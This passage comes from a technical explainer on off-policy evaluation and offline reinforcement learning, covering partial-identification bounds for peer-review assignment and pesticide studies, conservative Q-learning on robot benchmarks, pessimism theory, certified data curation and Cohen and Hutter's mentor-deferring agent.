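Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose $L$ is 0.5 and every unseen match lies 0.2 from a recorded match with an outcome of 0.6. Each unseen outcome is then between 0.5 and 0.7, so the value is between 0.58 and 0.62. A larger $L$ widens the value's range, which equals the Manski range at $L=3$.

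These ranges treat the covered part as known exactly. With real data, a confidence interval must add a margin for chance at each end.

### Results for the two venues

Saveski and colleagues varied the weights in the scoring formula and the cap. At the workshop, weights of up to 75% on text similarity, with the rest on bids, produced similar assignments with similar expertise. Between 75% and 90%, expertise was higher than under the logging policy, even using only the Manski bound. Above 90%, too many matches were missing for a clear answer, and models fitted to the records gave different predictions for the missing outcomes.

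At AAAI, the Manski ranges were too wide to be useful. Under monotonicity or smoothness assumptions, giving text similarity little weight relative to subject area appeared to lower expertise, while giving positive bids more weight appeared to raise it slightly. Removing the cap made little difference at either venue, so this protection against fraud seems to have sacrificed little expertise.

The recorded outcomes fit the assumptions only roughly. When one recorded match was at least as good as another on every measure and better on one, its expertise rating was at least as high in 80% of cases at the workshop and 76% at AAAI. For the smoothness assumption, the researchers chose values of $L$ so that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of comparisons between recorded matches violated it. Their program first adjusts the recorded ratings as little as possible until they obey the assumption, then finds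 the lowest and highest possible values for the missing ratings.

They also tested whether the method could detect a bad assignment. Using only matches with a nonzero probability under the logging policy, they compared the assignments with the highest and lowest total scores. The only missing outcomes were reviews that reviewers had not submitted or organisers had reassigned. The table gives the published 95% intervals for mean expertise.

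| Assignment | Manski | Monotonicity | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, highest score | 2.612–2.705 | 2.655–2.678 | 2.650–2.674 |
| Workshop, lowest score | 2.552–2.613 | 2.552–2.599 | 2.552–2.594 |
| AAAI, highest score | 3.392–3.521 | 3.476–3.478 | 3.476–3.481 |
| AAAI, lowest score | 3.259–3.385 | 3.339–3.342 | 3.340–3.344 |

These intervals are almost certainly too narrow. The paper's formula divides the variance of the estimate by the number of reviews a second time, which makes the margin for chance about 17 times too small at the workshop and 92 times too small at AAAI. Because of the cap, the log contains only about half of the matches in either AAAI assignment. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, estimating the average of 8,450 ratings from half of them leaves a margin of about ±0.02. By this rough calculation, the AAAI intervals should be at least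 0.04 wide, but some of the published ones are under 0.003.

The AAAI gap of about 0.14 may remain in a corrected calculation. At the workshop, the same reasoning gives a margin of about ±0.12, larger than the gap between the two assignments, so the improvement from weighting text more heavily there is also uncertain. The mistake affects only the allowance for chance, not the method of bounding missing outcomes.

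### Solving the linear programs

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, developed the smoothness method further. They first fit a model $\hat m$ to the covered choices, then find the lowest possible uncovered part by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,\mu(x_i)=0}\pi(x_i)\,t_i$$

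$$\text{subject to}\quad |t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j),\qquad 0\le t_i\le 1,\qquad t_i=\hat m(x_i)\ \text{ if }\ \mu(x_i)>0.$$

Here $\pi(x_i)$ and $\mu(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the target and logging policies make choice $x_i$, and $t_i$ is a possible value of that choice's expected outcome. The constraints fix $t_i$ at the model's prediction for covered choices and let it vary within the smoothness limit for the others. Maximising the same sum gives the upper end. For monotonicity, a similar program replaces the smoothness limit with constraints on the order of the outcomes.

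A general-purpose solver could need a number of steps that grows as $n^5$. Khan and colleagues proved that the smoothness program has a simple solution, which takes about $n^2$ steps. For each unseen choice, the lowest possible outcome is

$$t_i=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j:\,\mu(x_j)>0}\big[\hat m(x_j)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big).$$

The analyst can ignore constraints between unseen choices, because comparing an unseen choice directly with a covered one is always at least as informative as comparing them through another unseen choice.

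A more distant record can be more useful than the nearest one. With $L=0.5$, a recorded outcome of 0.6 at distance 0.2 implies a minimum of 0.5, while a recorded outcome of 0.9 at distance 0.5 implies a minimum of 0.65. The nearer record still sets the maximum, at 0.7.

In one test, they used an hour of data from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen news articles at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a more careful policy, which showed users who seemed unlikely to click only a selected half of the articles. They then evaluated policies that showed more of these users the full range. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked coverage. With $L=1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski ranges. The fitted model alone overestimated the click rate. For the larger values of $L$, the ranges consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the fully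 random data.

In a second test, built from a data set on yeast, the Manski range was less reliable with small samples. With 1,000 records, it contained the true value or missed it by at most 0.01 in only 75% of samples, even though the test was built so that its assumption held. With 10,000 records, the figure was 99%. Small samples are a problem because these ranges don't allow for chance variation in the covered part.

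### What the smoothness limit rules out

Suppose all the unseen choices in the earlier example would fail completely, with an outcome of 0. The true value would then be 0.48, below the range of 0.58–0.62. A fall from 0.6 to 0 over a distance of 0.2 requires a slope of 3, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. But the records can't rule out such a fall, because it would happen entirely where there are no records. If the worry is that an untried action might cause sudden harm, setting a low smoothness limit assumes that it won't.

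The definition of distance matters too. Two drugs may be close on every recorded measure but differ in an interaction that nobody measured. When choices have many recorded characteristics, most choices may be far from any in the log, and the range becomes too wide to be useful.

Whether smoothness is plausible depends partly on why the action is missing from the records. At the two venues, a match usually had no chance of being made because the software had found slightly better ones, and most unseen matches closely resembled recorded ones. The median distance to the nearest recorded match at AAAI was 0.0011, so even $L=100$ would allow a typical difference of only 0.11 on the five-point scale. However, Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that actions can also be missing because of safety constraints, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients. In such cases, the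 actions just outside the records may be the ones that start to cause harm.

### Trying several limits

Khan and colleagues advise deciding what the policy must achieve and finding the largest $L$ at which it still does so, rather than committing to a single $L$. If the policy in the example needs a value of at least 0.55, it meets this requirement for any $L$ up to 1.25. Subject experts can then debate whether outcomes could change faster than that.

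Data can show that a limit $L$ is too small. In the yeast test, the fitted model violated $L=1$ in 21% of samples of 1,000 records and in nearly all samples of 3,000 or more. It violated $L=2$ in no samples of 4,000 but in 89% of samples of 10,000. It never violated limits of 3 or more. But this check gives only a minimum for $L$, because outcomes may change faster outside the covered region, and its result depends on the model.

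Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, increase $L$ until the conclusion changes, then compare that value with the slopes of a model fitted to the well-covered records. They tested this on data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, after removing some records to create poor coverage. A limit based on the 80th percentile of the slopes was enough for the interval to contain the true effect among people with poor coverage. In a separate simulation, low limits could understate the uncertainty, and the 95th percentile gave reliable intervals. An analyst therefore can't safely use the same percentile everywhere.

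*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026), a health study, shows how much can depend on this assumption. It examines how less pesticide use near the homes of 259 women in California would affect their risk of high blood pressure. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes tended to rise and fall together. Reducing all seven by 20% would leave at least 97% of the women inside the covered region, but reducing only one class, neonicotinoids, by 20% would put nearly half outside it.

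A standard analysis, which relied on a model's predictions outside the covered region, found a lower risk for every neonicotinoid reduction of 8% or more. Koo and colleagues instead allowed the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of distance, a limit suggested by slopes in the data. Their 95% interval included zero effect for every reduction of 12% or more, so the apparent benefit of large reductions depended on extrapolation. Their intervals are also uncertain, because the theoretical guarantee does not fully cover the version of the method they used for this small sample. A version that split the sample gave intervals several times wider.

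### Changing the question

Tamano replaces the smoothness assumption with one that uses information from before the decision. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug for patients whose blood pressure is above a threshold today. Among patients with the same reading last month, some are below the threshold today and receive the drug. Weights based on last month's reading can therefore exist even where weights based on today's do not. The method gives an unbiased estimate if, among patients with the same earlier reading and treatment, the outcome model's error does not vary with today's reading. But if the drug is dangerous only above the threshold, the error of a model fitted to the patients below it may vary with today's reading, and those patients provide no evidence of the danger.

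Another option is to evaluate a similar policy that the records do cover. Kara Rudolph and other researchers, who analysed the same group of women before Koo and colleagues did, redefined the neonicotinoid policy so that a woman's exposure stayed the same whenever reducing it would have required extrapolation. This avoids assumptions about unseen combinations, but the result applies only to the new policy. In simulations, Koo and colleagues tried a related shortcut and dropped people for whom the policy had poor coverage. The resulting intervals contained the effect for the remaining people 91% to 97% of the time. They contained the effect for everyone only 37% of the time with 500 records. With 5,000 records, this fell to 5% because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the effect for the remaining people.

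Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, argue that changing the question is often unnecessary. If outcomes run from 0 to 1 and few people lack coverage, Manski bounds may be narrow enough. For example, if the covered part of a treatment's effect is 0.10 and the records lack untreated outcomes for 5% of people, the lower limit is 0.05, which still shows a positive effect. At 15%, the lower limit would be −0.05, so the effect could be negative. Their method can also treat very rare actions as missing, much as clipping did at Bing. In their simulations with poor coverage, this gave shorter and more reliable intervals than standard estimates.

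Their objection is strongest when the aim is to learn the effect of a particular treatment. An organiser who only has to choose a policy can combine the old and new ones. A conference could use a new scoring formula wherever the old system might have made the same choice, and keep the old choice elsewhere, provided that no reviewer gets too many papers. In the example, if the old choices for the remaining 20% average 0.5, they add 0.10 to the 0.48 from the new formula's choices, for a total of 0.58 with no smoothness assumption. The conference could adopt this combined policy without a trial, although it would still know nothing about the new matches it had left out.

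## Conservative Q-learning on robot-control data: avoiding an action without showing it is bad

A conference can keep its old choice wherever its records don't cover the new one. Programs that learn a policy from a log can apply the same caution by giving a low value to any action with little data behind it. The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They tested it mainly on logs from simulated robots, and other researchers have since applied it to the records of stroke patients. Because the method can give an action a low value simply for lack of data, a low value is a reason to avoid the action for now but doesn't show that it is bad.

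### How a wrong guess spreads

Like the doubly robust estimates in the Adobe case, conservative Q-learning uses a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward that follows an action. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. To learn a Q-function from a log, a program starts with arbitrary values and improves them with the *Bellman update*. If action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the update moves the value of that action towards

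$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a'),$$

where $Q_k$ is the current Q-function. This is the reward plus the discounted estimate of everything that follows. No importance weights multiply along the sequence, so the method avoids the curse of horizon that Thomas and colleagues met at Adobe. But the sum runs over the actions that the target policy would take in $s'$, and the log may not contain them.

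Suppose a hopping robot pushes off, earns a reward of 1 and lands in a new state. The log contains only gentle pushes from that state, worth 10 in future reward. A neural network trained on the log will also estimate a value for a hard push. Suppose it estimates 20, when a hard push would actually make the robot fall and earn 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first push should be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. But a policy that picks the action with the highest value chooses the hard push, so the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. If the step before also earned 1, its value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, and the error continues to spread to earlier steps.

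In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try the hard push, fall over and correct the estimate. Training on a fixed log allows no such correction. Because the policy is trained to maximise the Q-function, it also tends to choose the actions whose values are most overestimated.

Luck can also make an inferior action look best, even when every action appears in the log. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single decision. The best action always earns 0.5, while each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the log contains ten of these inferior actions, tried once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one earned 1. A program that picks the action with the highest average in the log would then choose one whose true average is 0.25.

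Their remedy, which Bottou and colleagues also used at Bing, is to pick the action with the highest lower confidence bound. If the best action has 1,000 records, its bound at 95% confidence is about 0.06 below its average, or about 0.44. For an action tried once, the bound is 1.74 below the average, so even if that try returned 1, the bound is −0.74.

### The conservative objective

With a neural network and a continuous range of movements, there is no simple count of records to put into such a margin. Kumar and colleagues therefore changed what the network minimises during training. At each round, the new Q-function is the one that makes this sum smallest:

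$$\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{lowers the policy's actions}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\mu}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{raises the logged actions}}\Big)+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\hat B Q_k(s,a))^2\big]}_{\text{fits the Bellman update}}.$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\hat\mu$ is the logging policy estimated from $D$, and $\hat B Q_k$ is the result of the Bellman update for a recorded step. The squared term on its own is ordinary Q-learning from a log. The lowering term penalizes high values for the actions that the target policy $\pi$ would take in the recorded states. The raising term rewards high values for the actions in the log. These two terms cancel where the policy and the log agree. The number $\alpha$ sets how cautious the method is.

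With a single decision, the minimum has a simple formula. If $\bar r(a)$ is the average recorded reward of action $a$, then

$$\hat Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}-1\right).$$

The fraction is the importance weight. For a policy that always chooses an action with propensity $p$, the penalty is $\alpha(1/p-1)$, which is $\alpha$ when $p$ is 0.5 and $99\alpha$ when $p$ is 0.01. An action that the policy never takes has a weight of zero, so its value goes up by $\alpha$.

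### What the theorem bounds

Because some values go up, the Q-function is not a lower bound for every action. What Kumar and colleagues proved concerns the policy's expected value, which averages over the actions the policy takes. Let $\hat V(s)$ be that average according to the learned Q-function and $V(s)$ the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every state $s$ in the log,

$$\hat V(s)\;\le\;V(s)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(\alpha\,\Delta(s_t)-\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\right)\right],$$

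$$\Delta(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The sum runs over the states the policy visits, starting from $s$. At each state, $\alpha\Delta$ is the penalty and the fraction after it is an allowance for sampling error. In that fraction, $n(s)$ is the number of records of the state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $\delta$ and on how variable the rewards and transitions are. If the penalty is at least as large as the allowance in every state, $\hat V$ is a lower bound. So $\alpha$ has to be large enough to meet this condition, though it can be smaller as the log grows. With no sampling error, any positive $\alpha$ would be enough.

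The proof assumes that every action appears in every recorded state, because $\Delta$ divides by the estimated propensity. This makes the guarantee less clear where coverage is poor, which is where the method is mainly used. The guarantee also fails if the policy matches the log exactly in some state, because $\Delta$ is then zero there and no value of $\alpha$ can offset the sampling error.

Kumar and colleagues also analysed a version without the raising term. With a large enough $\alpha$, it gives a separate, looser lower bound for each action.

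### Good and bad actions with the same penalty

The penalty measures how unfamiliar an action is, regardless of whether it is harmful. In this example, one action makes up 98% of the logged records and two others make up 1% each, with $\alpha=0.01$ and rewards from 0 to 1. The last column gives the conservative value of a policy that always takes the action.

| Action | Share of log | Average recorded reward | Conservative value |
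|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Rare and apparently good | 1% | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Rare and apparently bad | 1% | 0.1 | −0.89 |

Both rare actions lose 0.99 and end up far below the common one. The penalty depends on an action's share of the log rather than its number of records. If the log has 100 records, each rare action appears once, and nobody can tell whether its reward was luck. If the log has a million, each appears 10,000 times, and Hoeffding's inequality places the good one above 0.88 and the bad one below 0.12. The conservative values are the same for both logs unless someone lowers $\alpha$. Under the theorem, $\alpha$ could be a hundred times smaller for the larger log, and the good rare action would then score highest, at 0.89.

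So a low conservative value can mean that an action did badly, that it is rare, or both. With only 100 records, avoiding the two rare actions is reasonable because a familiar alternative has a tolerable result, but the data don't show whether the rare actions are bad. To reject an action as bad, an analyst needs an upper bound on its value, which requires coverage, as the Bing case showed. A pessimistic method computes only low estimates, and a low estimate can't show that the true value is low.

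Once deployed, a policy that avoids an action produces no new records of it, so the next log contains an even smaller share of that action and the next penalty is larger. A company that retrains on its own logs could therefore permanently drop a good action without any evidence against it.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) raised a related objection in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that cautious methods treat rare but valuable records much like missing actions. They built million-step logs for two simulated robots by mixing records from an expert policy with records of random movement. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, conservative Q-learning produced worse policies, although even the log with 90% random records contained 100,000 expert steps. The smaller number of expert records may explain part of the decline, so the test does not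 isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Predicted and actual values

D4RL is a public collection of logs from simulated robots and similar tasks, which researchers use to compare methods that learn without new trials. Because the robots are simulated, anyone can run a learned policy and measure how well it performs. Kumar and colleagues did this in 2020 for a one-legged robot called the hopper. The table shows the value each method predicted for its own policy minus the value the policy achieved, so positive numbers are overestimates.

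| Source of the log | Conservative Q-learning | Without the raising term | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43.20 | −151.36 | 24,050 | 65.93 |
| Mixture of policies | −10.93 | −22.87 | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| One medium policy | −7.48 | −156.70 | 885,000 | 4.32 |

The fourth column shows a common precaution at the time, which was to train several networks and use the lowest of their predictions. With two networks instead of 20, the overestimate on the last log was 26 trillion. Networks trained on the same log can all overrate the same missing action, so their agreement is poor evidence that the prediction is right. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the logged actions without lowering any values. On the last log its prediction was the closest of all but slightly too high, and a safety limit should not be an overestimate.

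Conservative Q-learning underestimated the policy's value in all three rows, and the version without the raising term underestimated it by far more, as the theory predicts. The test was small, though, with three logs from one robot.

Conservative Q-learning often produced much better policies than earlier methods, especially when a log mixed good and bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance, it scored 91 with a mixed log for a two-legged walker, while the best alternative in the comparison scored under 3. On logs from a single policy, it usually performed about as well as the best alternative. Every method scored close to zero on a task that required a robotic hand to move an object, where caution could not make up for skills missing from the log.

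Researchers still use conservative Q-learning as a baseline. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared it with plain imitation of the log, implicit Q-learning, and a new variant of implicit Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning is a later method that never evaluates actions outside the log. The new variant also lowers the reward of each recorded step according to the step's distance from the ten nearest records. The scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

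| Robot | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 27.7 ± 10.9 | 45.4 ± 0.8 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 |
| Hopper | 51.9 ± 20.3 | 82.6 ± 21.1 | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 |
| Walker | 43.2 ± 25.8 | 78.3 ± 18.9 | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 |

The new method has a sizeable lead over conservative Q-learning only on the hopper, and with five runs and a spread of 21 points, that lead could be partly luck. Its main advantages are that it needs less computing and that its hopper results varied much less from run to run. Its penalty relies on the kind of smoothness assumption that Khan and colleagues used for peer review, so it has the same weakness if values drop suddenly outside the records.

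### Why the network's estimate is not a certificate

The lower-bound theorem for conservative Q-learning doesn't apply to the way people use the method, so it doesn't justify treating the method's output as a certificate.

The main proof covers a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extended it to linear models and to a simplified model of neural networks, and left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. A deep network doesn't store values separately, so lowering one value can change others. Steier warns that applying the bounds for linear models to features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence.

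The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to exceed a threshold, which nobody can calculate in practice because it depends on the constant $C$ and on the worst-covered state. In the robot experiments, a separate procedure tuned $\alpha$ automatically during training. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so nearly every state appears in the log only once, which makes the sampling allowance very large.

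Even where the theorem applies, the resulting bound can be useless. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards from 0 to 1, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. If $C$ is 1, for illustration, and there are 10,000 records of every state, the sampling allowance is 1 per step, or 100 over the discounted future. A penalty just large enough to cover it also adds up to 100, so the estimate could be anywhere from 200 below the true value to equal to it.

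The D4RL comparison doesn't fill this gap, because it needed the policy's actual value. Someone who has only a log would have to run the policy to get that value, which is the trial they wanted to avoid. They could hold back part of the log and use it to compute a separate bound for the finished policy, as Thomas and colleagues did at Adobe. But for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions in each run, the product of the weights would usually make this bound too wide to be useful.

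### Why covering one good policy can be enough

The theory of pessimism is stronger for simpler methods that subtract an explicit margin. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) divides the possible loss from learning on a log into three parts. *Intrinsic uncertainty* comes from having too few records of what the best policy would do. *Spurious correlation* arises because the same data determine both the errors in the estimates and the choice of action, so the choice favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated. The third part comes from failing to pick the action with the highest estimate, and is zero if the program does pick it.

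Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last decision. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state for each action, subtracts a margin $\Gamma$, and chooses the action with the highest result. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the true value.

The single-decision case shows why this works. Let $a^*$ be the best action, $\hat a$ the chosen one, $r$ a true value and $\hat r$ its estimate. Then

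$$r(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)\;\le\;\hat r(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\le\;\hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\le\;r(\hat a).$$

The outer steps hold because each estimate is within its margin, and the middle one holds because the program chose $\hat a$ for having the highest score. So the loss is at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$, which doesn't depend on the margins of the other actions. In the example with ten rarely tried actions, this bound is about 0.11, and it would be almost the same with a thousand of them. Choosing the action with the highest average does not guarantee this bound.

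Jin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for sequences, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The log therefore needs to cover only that path, rather than everything any policy might do. The people or programs behind the log may have chosen their actions in any way, provided that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. Confounding would violate this condition.

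Rashidinejad and colleagues expressed the coverage requirement as a number $C^*$, the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair appears in the log. With a single decision, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log. The expected loss then shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with $N$ records, so an action with a 1% share needs 50 times as many records as one with a 50% share for the same expected loss. The same guarantee holds relative to any policy the log covers, even if a better policy is not covered.

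They also found that the margin is not always the best method. If the policy that produced the log chooses the best action more than half the time, picking the most frequent action does better, because its chance of error falls exponentially with the number of records. But this fails completely when the most frequent action is poor, and one cannot tell from the log alone which case applies.

Later work has tightened the margins. The 2025 review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* describes margins that use the observed variance, as the empirical Bernstein bound does. With such margins, the loss depends on how rarely the best policy's states and actions appear in the log and on how unpredictable their outcomes are.

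### An argument against always being pessimistic

These results show that pessimism works when the log covers a good policy, but not that it is the only sensible rule. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared three rules for choosing among actions when action $i$ has $n_i$ records. The neutral rule picks the action with the highest average. The pessimistic rule first subtracts a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ from each average, and the optimistic rule adds it. They judged each rule by its regret, the expected gap in value between the best action and the chosen one.

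In the worst case, all three rules are equally good up to a logarithmic factor. The action with the fewest records determines the worst case, because it might be the best or the worst action and no rule can determine which.

Which rule does better depends on the log. If the log contains many records of a good action, the pessimistic rule will choose one at least about as good, while the optimistic rule may choose an untested bad one. If the log contains many records of bad actions and few of good ones, the pessimistic rule chooses a bad action and the optimistic rule does better. Xiao and colleagues proved that any rule that comes close to the best achievable result on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best achievable result on another.

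They did find reasons to prefer pessimism. When the well-recorded actions are picked at random, the pessimistic rule usually has a better guarantee than the optimistic one. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, its guarantee is better in at least 99.6% of cases, but with two actions the figure is only 50%. They also showed that the pessimistic rule is close to optimal when its performance on each problem is judged against how hard it is to predict the best action's value.

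People usually log a policy that they chose because it worked tolerably well, which favours pessimism. But if the log comes from a period when everyone used a poor treatment, pessimism would preserve the mistake. As Steier notes, pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered regions even when those regions have high true value.

Regret also counts a missed improvement and an equally large new harm as the same loss, so it leaves out one reason for pessimism, the fear of an irreversible accident. That reason rests on a judgement about how bad different errors would be, not on evidence in the log about the action.

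### A certificate for the training data

If a bound on a learned policy cannot be established, it may still be possible to certify the data the policy learns from. Haroon and Fleming did this in *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026) for simulated robots that have a task to complete and a safety budget, such as a limit on the total penalty for entering hazardous areas. Similar methods usually need to know the penalty for every recorded step, but theirs needs only comparisons of which short clips are safer and labels for whether each of 200 whole runs exceeded its budget.

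A program learns from the comparisons to score each run for safety. The next stage keeps the runs that score above some threshold and applies a statistical test to that selection. Suppose the threshold keeps the top 15% of runs, which will include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. If more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among those 30 would be less than 10%, so finding four or fewer certifies the selection. The procedure then tries lower thresholds, one at a time, and stops at the first failure. If even the strictest threshold fails, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. Finally, a new policy learns to imitate the selected runs.

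The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming state that they certify the training set, not the policy. A policy that imitates the selected runs can make small mistakes that lead it into situations absent from those runs, and some of the runs it imitates may be unsafe.

The procedure certified four of the 15 tasks, while the resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12, including all four certified tasks. The result was therefore inconclusive for eight tasks whose policies were within budget. In another uncertified task, a swimming robot had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The team found out which policies were within budget only by running them in the simulator.

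The 10% guarantee limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate in any one use of the procedure, counting uses that end in refusal. When certificates are rare, a larger share of them can therefore be wrong. If the procedure issued a certificate in only 20% of its uses, up to half of those certificates could be false without breaking the guarantee. The labels in these experiments came from the simulator's cost function, so the results don't include human mistakes in judging safety.

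Selecting whole runs mattered. When the team instead gave more weight to individual steps that looked safe, the policies often exceeded their budgets, even with the exact costs. On two of the tasks, the average cost reached 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. Avoiding a hazard often takes a series of movements, and imitating only some of them may not be enough.

### Deferring to a mentor

A pessimistic program that works only from a fixed log cannot find out whether the actions it avoids are good. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe.

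The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, such as 95%. For each plan, it calculates the expected reward under the selected model that is worst for that plan, and it prefers the plan for which this reward is highest.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own earnings by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case estimate is zero for every plan.

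Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before and that a reasonably simple program could detect. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

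$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true world model and $c$ depends on the event.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before then, no experience can distinguish the two worlds. If $\beta$ is high enough, the imaginary world stays on the list, and any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent avoids the event for this reason alone, so it would also avoid a harmless or beneficial one, and the designers do not have to describe in advance what they fear.

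The result is a mathematical ideal rather than a working method, because the calculation is intractable with a rich list of world models. The list must also include the true world, whose initial probability may be tiny. If $c\,w$ is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long time before the agent takes over could raise the true model's probability. The guarantees about performance and requests for help hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

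The agent can improve freely on its mentor's choices where it has experience. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But the mentor generally has to introduce new kinds of event. When the mentor takes an unfamiliar action, the agent sees the result and can revise its estimate. That is a real trial, and the evidence that it was acceptable has to come from the mentor's judgement, because the log contains none.

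## Constructed decision problems in which one trial is worth a vast number of records

When Cohen and Hutter's mentor tries an unfamiliar action, one trial supplies evidence that the whole log lacked. Theorists have built artificial decision problems to find out how much more one trial can reveal than a log. The simplest is a lock that opens after 20 correct choices between left and right. A logging policy that tosses a coin for each choice produces any given sequence on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. If someone proposes a particular sequence, a log of 1,048,576 random attempts has a 37% chance of not containing it, while running the sequence once shows whether it opens the lock.

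The trial is so valuable only because someone has named the sequence. For a person with no idea of the combination, one attempt rules out one possibility in a million. Interaction helps such a person if the lock shows how far each attempt got, for example by jamming at the first wrong choice. Each failure then reveals one more correct choice, so opening the lock takes at most 21 attempts. A log of 1,000 random attempts would reveal only about the first ten choices, because so few attempts get further.

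If records also started from locks left partly solved at every stage, 40 records, one for each choice at each stage, would be enough to reveal the combination. No record would have to contain the whole sequence, because an analyst could join the steps together.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation joins steps in this way when there are too many states to list. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes it as the prototype of many popular methods. The analyst first chooses a family of functions to represent the Q-function. In the linear case, each state-action pair has a list of $d$ known numbers, its *features* $\phi(s,a)$, and its value is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. The method then works backwards:

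1. At the last decision, fit the coefficients $\theta$ to the recorded rewards by least squares.
2. At the decision before it, give each record a target, which is its reward plus the fitted value of the action the target policy would take in the next state. Fit new coefficients to these targets.
3. Repeat until the first decision. The fitted value of the target policy's first action is the estimate.

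In symbols, the coefficients for decision $h$ are

$$\hat\theta_h=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\Big(\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\theta-r_i-\phi(s_i',\pi(s_i'))^\top\hat\theta_{h+1}\Big)^2.$$

This is the Bellman update from the previous case, applied to a fixed policy. It avoids the growing weights of the Adobe case, but the next state may be unlike any in the log, and the fitted formula then has to extrapolate. If extrapolation doubles the error at every step, an error of 0.001 at the last of 20 decisions grows to more than 500 at the first.

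### A log that covers every feature

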